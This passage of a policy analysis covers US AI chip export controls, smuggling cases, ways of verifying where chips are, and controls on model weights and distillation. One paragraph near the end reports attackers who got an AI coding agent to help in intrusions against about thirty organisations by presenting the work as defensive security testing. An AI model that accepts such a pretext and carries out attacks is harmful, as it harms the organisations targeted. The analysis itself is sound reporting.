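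Meanwhile the government was letting better chips into China itself. It had required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but approved sales that August. In January 2026 it went further by easing licensing for the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

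Under BIS's conditions, sales of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and the exporter must show that the sales will not leave American buyers short. The exporter must also check its customers and have an independent laboratory test the chips. The volume cap, which is unusual for an export control, does not limit Chinese computing power to a fixed amount, since it rises whenever American customers buy more.

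BIS justified the H200 decision by the benefits of American leadership in AI, and no discovery of covert procurement explains it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at the same time, which suggests that trade policy had a large influence on the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and will be hard to enforce. Defenders of the policy can reply that officials at least know who has the chips after a licensed sale, which they would not know if the chips were smuggled.

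### November 2026: rented computing

BIS released its rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. By then Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips abroad for at least three years. The delay had both commercial and legal causes. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

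The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would change the law to give BIS power over remote use of controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS had supported the bill but then issued its rule under the existing law, which WilmerHale found hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government.

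#### The data-centre control

The new section 744.24 of the regulations requires a licence to supply advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres anywhere in the world. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Knows" has the same broad sense here as under a catch-all. Group D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

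An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 16,000). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure for either H100s or H200s, citing the news site TechCrunch.

A cluster of 750 H100s is small for training a leading model. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. At 16,000 TPP each, those chips total about 32.8 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. A customer restricted to 750 chips could still train for longer, fine-tune a published model or serve many users, but it would struggle to keep up with companies that have tens of thousands. The limit also allows fewer chips as chips improve. A data centre using chips twice as fast as the H100 would reach it with 375.

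The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share work or resources over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading chips over several buildings. Data centers that are not linked count separately, so a Chinese company could in principle rent 700 chips from each of several operators. This would work well enough for running models but would be much less useful for a single large training run, which needs fast connections between all the chips.

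It is not entirely clear how the limit counts several customers at one site. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it as a limit on access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster describe it as applying to companies together. If the limit applies to each company separately, one data centre could supply ten unrelated Chinese customers with 700 chips each. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to comment on how the threshold is added up, and this does seem to need clarification.

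This control does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also exempts computing power used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use heavily to rank or suggest products and content, provided that a report is filed with BIS. The exemption protects a large and fairly harmless business, but it depends on how the customer uses the chips, and the same chips can also train a language model.

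#### Duties of suppliers and data centres

A supplier must find out who a data centre's customers are and how the data centre checks them, including whether any are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people or companies in a D:5 country or Macau. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. Holland & Knight warn that BIS will otherwise presume the supplier knew.

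According to BIS's preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the control also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the data centre to train a model for a Chinese company or to provide one to it, so even an honest customer list may not show whether the control applies. A cover story is harder to maintain under this rule than under a catch-all because the supplier has to ask more questions and keep the answers, but a well-prepared front company can still give false answers.

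When a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use may need one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that whoever is using or transferring the chips must then get that licence. An operator in Europe that bought its chips for local customers would therefore need BIS's permission before turning more than 750 of them over to a Chinese client. Building the chips into a foreign-made server would not remove this requirement, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply.

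Data centres already providing this much computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". This threat is probably more useful than a fine against a foreign operator with no assets in the United States, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips soon falls behind its competitors. It is weaker against an operator that has already bought all the chips it wants.

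Goods already in transit when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. BIS will review applications for the new licences case by case, and companies cannot use the standard exemptions unless BIS allows it.

#### More countries

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries to which such exports already needed a licence. In deciding on an application, BIS will consider how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and might respond by restricting imports or adding organisations to the Entity List.

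Companies with American headquarters or parents do not need these licences if the supplier files monthly reports. Each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption is generous to American cloud providers, but the reports may be as useful as a licence because officials can compare the number of chips sent to a site with the number an inspector later finds there.

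Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the UAE, with an exception for certain pre-approved companies. Other law firms describe only the five countries. The UAE was already in one of the groups covered since October 2023, and BIS announced in July 2026 that it was easing controls for the UAE, so this part of the rule may adjust existing terms rather than extend the controls to a new country.

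#### Chip designers

BIS tightened the foundry rule at the same time. Foundries and packaging companies can no longer use two of the existing ways to show that a chip is harmless if its designer is located, or has its ultimate parent, in one of the restricted groups or the five added countries. In most of these cases, the designer itself must be approved or authorized. A separate provision requires a licence to ship an advanced data-centre chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized.

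Only designers from Taiwan and two groups of countries friendly to the United States can qualify as authorized. Israel is in neither group, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers unless BIS has already approved them individually. Israel has a substantial chip industry and had no part in the Huawei case, so its exclusion looks like a side effect of using country groups that BIS drew up for other purposes.

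#### The claim about earlier rentals

BIS presented part of this as an existing restriction. The October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and BIS now says that phrase always covered a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user was such a company. A primary user is one that used more than half of the total computing power. BIS invites companies that broke this rule to disclose it voluntarily.

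BIS's claim that its controls barred such services before November 2026 is difficult to accept. Legal 500 says they did not, and BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 supports that reading, as does its backing for a bill that would give it the power to control such services. An operator that built a data centre for one Chinese customer in 2024 must now decide whether to disclose conduct that few lawyers would have called an offence at the time. BIS has a stronger argument about the export of the chips than about their rental. If the exporter knew that all the chips were for a Chinese company, the words "for an entity" can at least be read the way BIS reads them.

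The new rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier. The public can comment on the new controls until 19 January 2027. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (3 December 2026) describes the data-centre control in its original form. BIS has also kept adding to its other controls. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* mentions extra licence requirements for several companies from 23 November.

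Under the H200 policy, a Chinese company may now apply to import H200s, subject to case-by-case review. Under the November rule, a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent that company more than 750 of the same chips, also subject to case-by-case review. Treating the two alike is odd because renting is arguably safer, given that the operator can cut off the customer. If BIS approved many H200 sales and few rentals, it would push Chinese companies towards buying the chips, which is harder for it to reverse.

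### What allies have matched

The October 2022 controls were unilateral, and Mondaq warned that their long-term effect would depend on whether Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union adopted similar ones. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the most advanced chipmaking tools, matched some of the controls on chipmaking with their own restrictions in 2023. BIS adjusted its list that October, apparently to align it with theirs.

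In September 2024 BIS issued another rule, whose title describes its controls as consistent with those of "international partners". This was closer to how the nuclear suppliers work, with governments agreeing on technical entries and each putting them into its own law, but there was no formal regime that Russia could block. The American chip industry's trade association commented on the part of the rule on gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips (SIA, 2024).

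The December 2024 rule gave allied governments a more direct incentive to adopt their own controls, since their exporters would otherwise have to follow the American ones. It exempted companies in Japan and the Netherlands from the extended foreign direct product rule because their governments had adopted comparable controls. South Korea had no such exemption, and Mondaq expected its chip industry to suffer as a result.

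For finished AI chips, the United States has relied mainly on its own jurisdiction. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, so the foreign direct product rule covers them without help from the country where they are made. Enforcement does need foreign help, because American officials cannot inspect a warehouse in another country on their own authority. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures could give officials information they have lacked, though they are not a matching export control.

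### Which revisions followed covert procurement

| Change | What had come to light | Gap | Time taken | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance density, October 2023 | The A800 and H800 | Threshold | Under a year | Lawful redesign |
| 43 countries, October 2023 | Diversion through third countries | Destination | Up to a year | Covert procurement |
| Chipmaking tools, December 2024 | Huawei's 7-nanometre phone processor | Missing items and thresholds | 15 months | Domestic production, by means that remain unclear |
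| High-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | No particular case | Missing item | 26 months after the first chip rule | Lawful imports |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | TSMC silicon in a Huawei processor | Enforcement | Under 3 months | Apparent covert procurement |
| Guidance on subsidiaries, May 2026 | Doubt about an existing rule | Ownership | About a year | Earlier loosening |
| Data-centre control, November 2026 | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Remote access | At least 3 years | Apparently lawful workaround |
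| Five more countries, November 2026 | Heavy chip imports and a risk of diversion | Destination | Up to 3 years | Mixed |

The times in the table run from when a problem became public, or from the previous rule where no clearer date exists. The true delays could be longer because officials may have known earlier. In 2023, they had intelligence reports as well as press coverage.

Officials responded fastest in the Huawei case, where investigators had a physical object, a manufacturer they could identify and a company they could write to at once. The rule that followed did not need to restrict any new product. Officials took longest to respond to rented computing, even though providers advertised it and trade figures showed the chips arriving in Southeast Asia. They were slow because they doubted their legal authority and because many companies, including American ones, were profiting from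 the business.

The controls were widened at least as much because of lawful workarounds as because of covert procurement, so the nuclear precedent fits the chip controls only in part. It fits the controls on chipmaking tools best, because they cover what is used to make the core item, much as the 1992 list did.

BIS loosened controls for different reasons. It stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, made H200 sales possible and suspended the Affiliates Rule without finding that buyers had become more honest. Companies that try to predict the next change from the latest smuggling case will therefore often be wrong, as will analysts who treat each new control as evidence that smuggling has grown.

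## What discovered cases reveal about undiscovered ones

To judge whether its chip controls work, a government has to estimate how many chips got past them, but it can count only those that were found. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. These cases show in some detail how smugglers operate, but they are a poor guide to how much smuggling occurs. Estimating the total from them would require the detection probability (the chance that enforcers discover a given act of covert procurement), which is unknown.

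### How smuggled chips come to light

One of the best-documented prosecutions concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, though the company itself is not a defendant. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a senior vice president, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and that at least $510 million worth went to China (Associated Press, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). The contractor pleaded guilty in November, the vice president has pleaded not guilty and the sales manager is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

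The company's compliance team carried out an audit in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. A recording from that December allegedly shows the contractor and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers shortly before a Commerce Department inspection. An audit that misses this kind of deception is arguably worse than no audit, because a clean report makes the next order easier to approve.

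Sellers also have limited reason to look hard. A company faces criminal penalties only if it breaks the rules wilfully, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Companies therefore have an incentive to do just enough checking to stay out of trouble.

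Prosecutors mostly see smuggling that passes through places they can reach. In a Houston case, an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a made-up brand, SANDKYAN. In a Tampa case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say never completed a property deal. That operation allegedly sent China at least 50 H200 chips, several batches of H100s and ten supercomputers (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Servers assembled in Taiwan and sold to a buyer in Malaysia may never enter the United States, so American investigators are less likely to notice them. Taiwanese prosecutors brought a case in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers had entered China.

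Officials can also know about a case for years before it appears in any count of prosecutions. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 after its monitoring picked up signs of diversion. In mid-2025 the department asked Nvidia for sales records and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after that. Nvidia says it had the department's permission. By mid-November 2026 the government had announced no charges, and Megaspeed says it complies with the law.

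The New York Times also reported that the investigation had stalled after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government responded with the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), which it said was meant partly to correct inaccurate information. It said that the Justice Department took over after the inspection and that the criminal investigation is continuing.

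Journalists often learn about smuggling from the people who do it. The news site The Information interviewed eight smugglers and traced an order for about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped the Chinese buyer set up a shell company with its own website, then rented space in a data centre so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went to China. Customs records probably wouldn't have revealed this. But smugglers may exaggerate, and the most careful ones presumably don't talk to reporters.

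Procurement documents come from the buyer's side, so they can identify the final user, which investigators often don't know. They may not show who supplied the chips or whether they arrived. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that favours stricter controls, cites a New York Times report that the Chinese armed forces sought Nvidia chips both before and after the controls began.

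Researchers learned a lot about American chips reaching Russia because Ukrainian soldiers recovered Russian weapons that contained them. As Grunewald and Fist note, nobody in China has a similar reason to collect the evidence.

### An estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist used reported cases to estimate how many AI chips smugglers took into China in 2024. Their estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. By these estimates, smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

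The smuggling estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times and draws each uncertain number at random from a chosen range. The model has two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy chips in fairly small lots for vendors in China. The Wall Street Journal had identified about 70 such vendors and verified 25 of them, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. In the other, between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. The model assigns a 75% chance that smugglers used only the vendors, a 20% chance that they used both routes and a 5% chance that the framework is wrong.

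The estimated total depends heavily on how many chips each vendor sells a month. The news reports imply that an average vendor sells about 200 chips a year, or about 17 a month, which is the bottom of the range. Seventy vendors would sell 14,000 chips a year at that rate. At 130 a month, the geometric midpoint of the range, they would sell about 109,000.

There is a case for estimating above the reported average, because reporters had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips and may have missed the most professional smugglers. But Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that reporters are more likely to find large orders, and that their own approach focuses on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail. In October 2023, their median estimate for 2024 was 12,500 chips. Their later estimate is eleven times as high, mainly because journalists had since reported much larger deals.

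They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Multiplying the 57 server listings by an average stock of 1,200 chips, and the 75 listings for individual cards by 400, gives a little under 100,000 chips. But only some sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

Some later cases are large enough to affect the estimate. The H100s in The Information's case cost about $50,000 each. At that price, the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case would represent about 10,000 chips. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth, or about 40,000 chips at the same price. These conversions are rough, because newer chips cost more and the shipments may span several years. If the allegations are true, a total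 of only 10,000 chips a year is hard to believe, but these cases do not show whether it is closer to 50,000 or 500,000.

Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) gives a larger number, reporting that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought "hundreds of thousands" of chips or servers. The article's headline applies the figure to chips, but its text applies it to servers, which typically hold eight chips each. The figure is a guess that one unnamed source gave the South China Morning Post. FDD says only that the number is unclear.

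A subsidiary that orders chips in its own name and keeps them in Malaysia hides neither the buyer nor the destination, so such purchases are not smuggling in the ordinary sense. The seller may still have broken the rules, since BIS's May 2026 guidance confirmed that these sales needed a licence, but investigators would find that out from the seller's accounts, without tracing a hidden shipment. Adding the figure to the 140,000 would also mix chips that entered China with chips that stayed outside it.

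### From chips found to chips missed

Suppose each smuggled chip has the same probability, p, of being discovered. If investigators find k chips, the estimated total is k/p. If they find 20,000, the estimated total is 40,000 when p is 0.5, with 20,000 still undiscovered, and 200,000 when p is 0.1, with 180,000 still undiscovered. Investigators have the same evidence in both cases. At $50,000 a chip, 20,000 chips are worth $1 billion, which is roughly the scale of the American prosecutions.

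Finding no diversions can also be weak evidence that none occurred. If 20 independent diversions each have a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that all of them escape is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Even with 58 diversions, investigators would find none about 5% of the time. A government that has never caught anyone diverting chips through a particular country can't conclude that it isn't happening unless it has good reason to think it would have noticed.

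Even if p were known exactly, the estimate would have a wide margin of error, because smugglers move chips in batches. Suppose 200,000 chips travel in 20 shipments of 10,000, each with a 10% chance of discovery. If investigators find two shipments, which is the average, the formula gives the right total. But about 12% of the time they find none and estimate zero, and about 13% of the time they find four or more and estimate at least 400,000.

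### Why the formula misleads

Officials don't know p, and they can't get it from Grunewald and Fist's estimate, which is extrapolated from discovered cases. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population. They mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose journalists know of ten smuggling networks and prosecutors know of six, with three on both lists. Journalists have then found half of the prosecutors' networks, so if they have also found half of all networks, there are about 20.

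Estimating the total number of cases from the overlap between prosecutors' and journalists' lists works only if the two lists are independent. Prosecutors and journalists learn of cases from each other's published work, so the overlap will probably be too large and the estimated total too low. A network that hides well from one group will also often hide well from the other.

Discoveries within a network are not independent either. The Super Micro contractor's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors request it. If he led them to five more shipments by the same people, k would rise by five, but investigators would be no better at finding unrelated smugglers. Dividing the new k by the old p would greatly overestimate the number of shipments elsewhere, because the five additional discoveries all came from one lucky arrest.

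Counting networks instead of chips would avoid this, but networks differ greatly in size. Janford's buyers allegedly handled hundreds of chips, and the Super Micro scheme probably handled thousands. Investigators are more likely to notice a large operation, so known networks are probably larger on average than hidden ones. Multiplying the number of hidden networks by the average size of known ones would then overestimate how many chips the hidden networks handled.

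Discovered cases also cluster on the routes that investigators watch. The five American prosecutions that EconoTimes reviews describe similar methods, including transit through Southeast Asia. Most smuggling may well go that way, but uneven detection could produce the same pattern. Suppose two routes each carry 100,000 smuggled chips, and investigators detect 20% of the chips on a route through Malaysia and 1% on the other. They would find 20,000 chips on the Malaysian route and 1,000 on the other, so Malaysia would account for 95% of the discoveries but only half of the trade.

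If officials respond to cases found in Malaysia by watching it more closely, they will find more cases there, which will seem to confirm that they were right. But smugglers will also have a reason to move to routes that are watched less. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that nearly 9,000 AI chips had reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company, which few people would have thought to watch.

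Counts based on discovered cases can overstate covert procurement as well as understate it. Many of the figures are allegations. In the Super Micro case, the orders totalled $2.5 billion, almost five times the minimum that prosecutors say went to China. Analysts can also detect a real purchase but misjudge its purpose, as happened with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

Trends are also hard to interpret. The Commerce Department claims that penalties in export control cases are 18 times higher than under the Biden administration. This could be because there were more violations, because investigators worked harder, or because a few companies paid very large settlements.

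### The people available to look

BIS spent about $55 million in 2024 on export enforcement for all controlled goods. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. They count six BIS export control officers across East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit what American officers can investigate in China.

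The administration has requested $450 million for BIS as a whole in fiscal year 2027, compared with a budget of $191 million in 2025. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) doubt that even this amount would fully close the gap.

Paying informants might raise the chance of detection more cheaply than hiring inspectors. Someone who works at a data centre knows whether the servers are real. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people for tips, and a Senate bill from April 2025 would create a similar programme for export violations. Rewards would probably work best against large schemes, which need more people to keep quiet.

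### How listing an item creates evidence

When an item needs a licence, the exporter has to tell officials who will receive it and how it will be used. Those records can help investigators even if officials approve every application. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors describe shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, with paperwork that looked valid when they left the United States. Exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time, so no application named a final user whom an investigator could later visit.

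Inspectors especially need such records, because they can't confirm that the right chips are in a building without knowing which chips should be there, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it has now. Existing record-keeping rules generally don't require inventory logs, although data centres in one pre-approved programme must keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

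Officials can collect this information without restricting sales. Grunewald and Fist propose that anyone who moves or sells more than 100 controlled AI items abroad within three months should have to notify BIS, giving each item's serial number, new owner and location. The owner would not need permission. They modelled the idea on an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras. The monthly reports in BIS's November 2026 rule serve part of the same purpose.

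Honest companies write most of the records that officials search. Chip smugglers can avoid applying for a licence, as illegitimate buyers of nuclear goods did, or they can lie. A lie becomes useful evidence when it conflicts with something else, such as when a company reports 2,107 servers at a site but none of them will switch on. Officials could probably find such conflicts in a register of AI servers, but a register of every cable and cooling pump in a data centre would mostly give them more to search through.

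### Checking chips after they leave

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Companies can forge them |
| On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and owners can stage equipment |
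| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Medium | Owners can fake the video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Owners can fake the video, and their staff hold the camera |
| Random return of chips | High | Needs a register of serial numbers, which owners can swap |
| Location check by signal delay | High | Works only when the chip is installed and connected |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Shows nothing about what happens after the sale |
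| Audit of the exporter's customer checks | Medium | Relies on exporters to report the right customers |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | A front company can choose a plausible business |
| Audit of computing supplied by cloud companies | Medium | Customers can split their work between providers |

The high rating for inspections looks generous after the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people they meet, test whether the machines work and examine the stickers for tampering. For stronger proof, inspectors could verify a chip's identity using the secret cryptographic key built into it. This check would probably have exposed the dummy servers, but each visit would take longer, and BIS has few people to send.

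Under the random return scheme, BIS would pick chips by serial number and give their owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If half of a site's chips have gone to China, five random requests have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% have gone, five requests have a 5% chance, and BIS would need about 300 to reach 95%. The method is therefore much better at detecting wholesale diversion than small leaks. A few requests should not burden an honest owner much. At one American supercomputing centre, staff already replaced about 0.45% of such chips a year because of faults.

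A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, because that time covers the trip in both directions. The chip signs its reply with its built-in key, so another machine can't easily answer for it. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look further from the server. A smuggler would need an unusually fast connection or control of one of the servers to make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia.

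Location checks are inexpensive, at under $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia's version appears to be limited to its newer Blackwell chips, though developers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The checks don't work while chips are in a ship or warehouse, which is when some smugglers relabel them.

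The Institute for Security and Technology reports that early versions of location checks can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but perhaps not northern Vietnam or Taiwan from China. Members of the institute's working group therefore saw the checks mainly as a way to decide which sites to investigate. If 50 of 1,000 data centres were diverting chips, a check that flagged 80% of them and 5% of the honest ones would flag 40 diverting sites and about 48 honest ones. Inspectors would find it much easier to visit 88 sites than 1,000, but a government that automatically cut off every flagged site would punish more honest companies than smugglers.

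Exporters check customers before the sale, when refusing is still easy. They establish who owns the buyer and compare the names with the Entity List and other official lists. This depends on good company records, but a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and exposing it can take years. Comparing a customer's business with its order gets only a low rating, but it would have given the exporter an obvious reason to question a property company buying AI chips.

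None of the location methods shows who is using a chip over a network. Avellar and Grunewald proposed audits of cloud companies before BIS issued its November 2026 rule on data centres, and the rule makes those audits more relevant. The audits would add up the calculations a customer ran over a period, but the rule limits the computing power available to restricted customers, so auditors would have to count the chips allotted to those customers. To catch customers who split their work among several cloud companies, auditors would also need the companies to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

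Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch half of all diversions would together catch 87.5%. But Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of the ten methods rely partly on documents or access that the exporter or owner provides. A company that fakes its inventory may defeat the document check, the audit and the inspection together, making the three barely better than one. A location check adds more because it depends on a key inside the chip. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA verification does, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

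All of these checks start from a recorded chip or customer. IAEA safeguards missed the plants that Iraq never declared, and an inspector working from a chip register could likewise miss chips that smugglers bought before the register began. To find those, investigators would still depend on informants, seized shipments and the buyers' own procurement documents.

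## What can be controlled when the item is a model

Smuggled chips have to be physically moved, so investigators can stop a shipment or search a warehouse. A trained AI model is a set of files containing its weights. A foreign buyer can obtain these files but may not need them. It can also use the model over a network while the developer keeps the weights, or train another model to imitate it. In this last method, called distillation, engineers send a strong model many questions and train a weaker model on its answers.

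Obtaining a model's weights, buying access to it and distilling it can all be lawful. Developers publish some weights for anyone to download, sell access to their models in most countries, and distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. The acquisition becomes covert when a buyer hides its identity or purpose because the developer or a government would otherwise refuse.

| What the buyer gets | How a covert acquisition works | Main trace | Control that could reach it |
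|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hacker or an employee copies the files | An unusual transfer out of the developer's network | A licence requirement for weights; laws against theft |
| Access to a running model | The buyer uses a false account or a reseller | The developer's records of accounts, payments and questions | A licence requirement for access; customer checks |
| A distilled copy | Many false accounts collect answers for training | Similar questions across accounts | A control on access, since the training happens in the buyer's own data centre |

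### Stolen weights

A developer can't switch off a stolen model or stop the thief from training away its safeguards. The size of the files helps defenders a little. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes and take about six hours to send at one gigabit per second. Capping outgoing data at a hundredth of that speed would stretch the transfer to almost a month, and the developer might notice it in that time. The cap would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive, which can hold 2.8 terabytes.

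An export control adds little against theft, because a thief is already committing a crime and won't apply for a licence. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files he stole concerned Google's AI chips and data-centre software, not model weights, but prosecutors could bring similar charges against someone who stole weights.

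A licence requirement is more useful when a developer plans to send weights abroad, for example to a foreign data centre that will run the model for local customers. Officials can then ask who will guard the files and refuse the licence if the answer is poor. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the files online, and Meta had no way to get them back.

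### Access under a false identity

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, prohibits access to its products from within China, but in September 2025 it detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the hackers deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The hackers then used it for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work of attacking about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

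The hackers gained the use of an advanced model without acquiring anything customs could have found. But they left a fuller record than a chip smuggler does, because a developer can see what each customer asks and what the model answers. The developer can also cut off access by closing the account, whereas a chip that has already reached China can't be cut off. Both advantages depend on the developer monitoring how its models are used. Anthropic required customers of its later Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, a policy it admitted hurt it with customers.

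### Distillation through false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to improve their own. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation the same month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. In an April memo Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold those responsible to account, but the memo did not impose a licence requirement.

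The figures and the attribution come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them without the account records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has campaigned for tighter chip controls. A false account is good evidence that somebody wanted to hide, but weaker evidence of who it was or whether the answers were used to train a particular model.

Distillation is hard to spot partly because the accounts average about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A developer has to notice that thousands of accounts pay in the same way, ask similar questions or become active together. It will find clumsy campaigns more easily than careful ones, so estimating undiscovered cases poses the same problem as it does with chips.

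Distillation also doesn't remove a company's need for chips. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. That many answers could teach a trained model particular skills, such as programming, but 16 billion tokens could not replace its basic training. Controlling computing power can therefore still be of some help to a government that wants to limit distillation.

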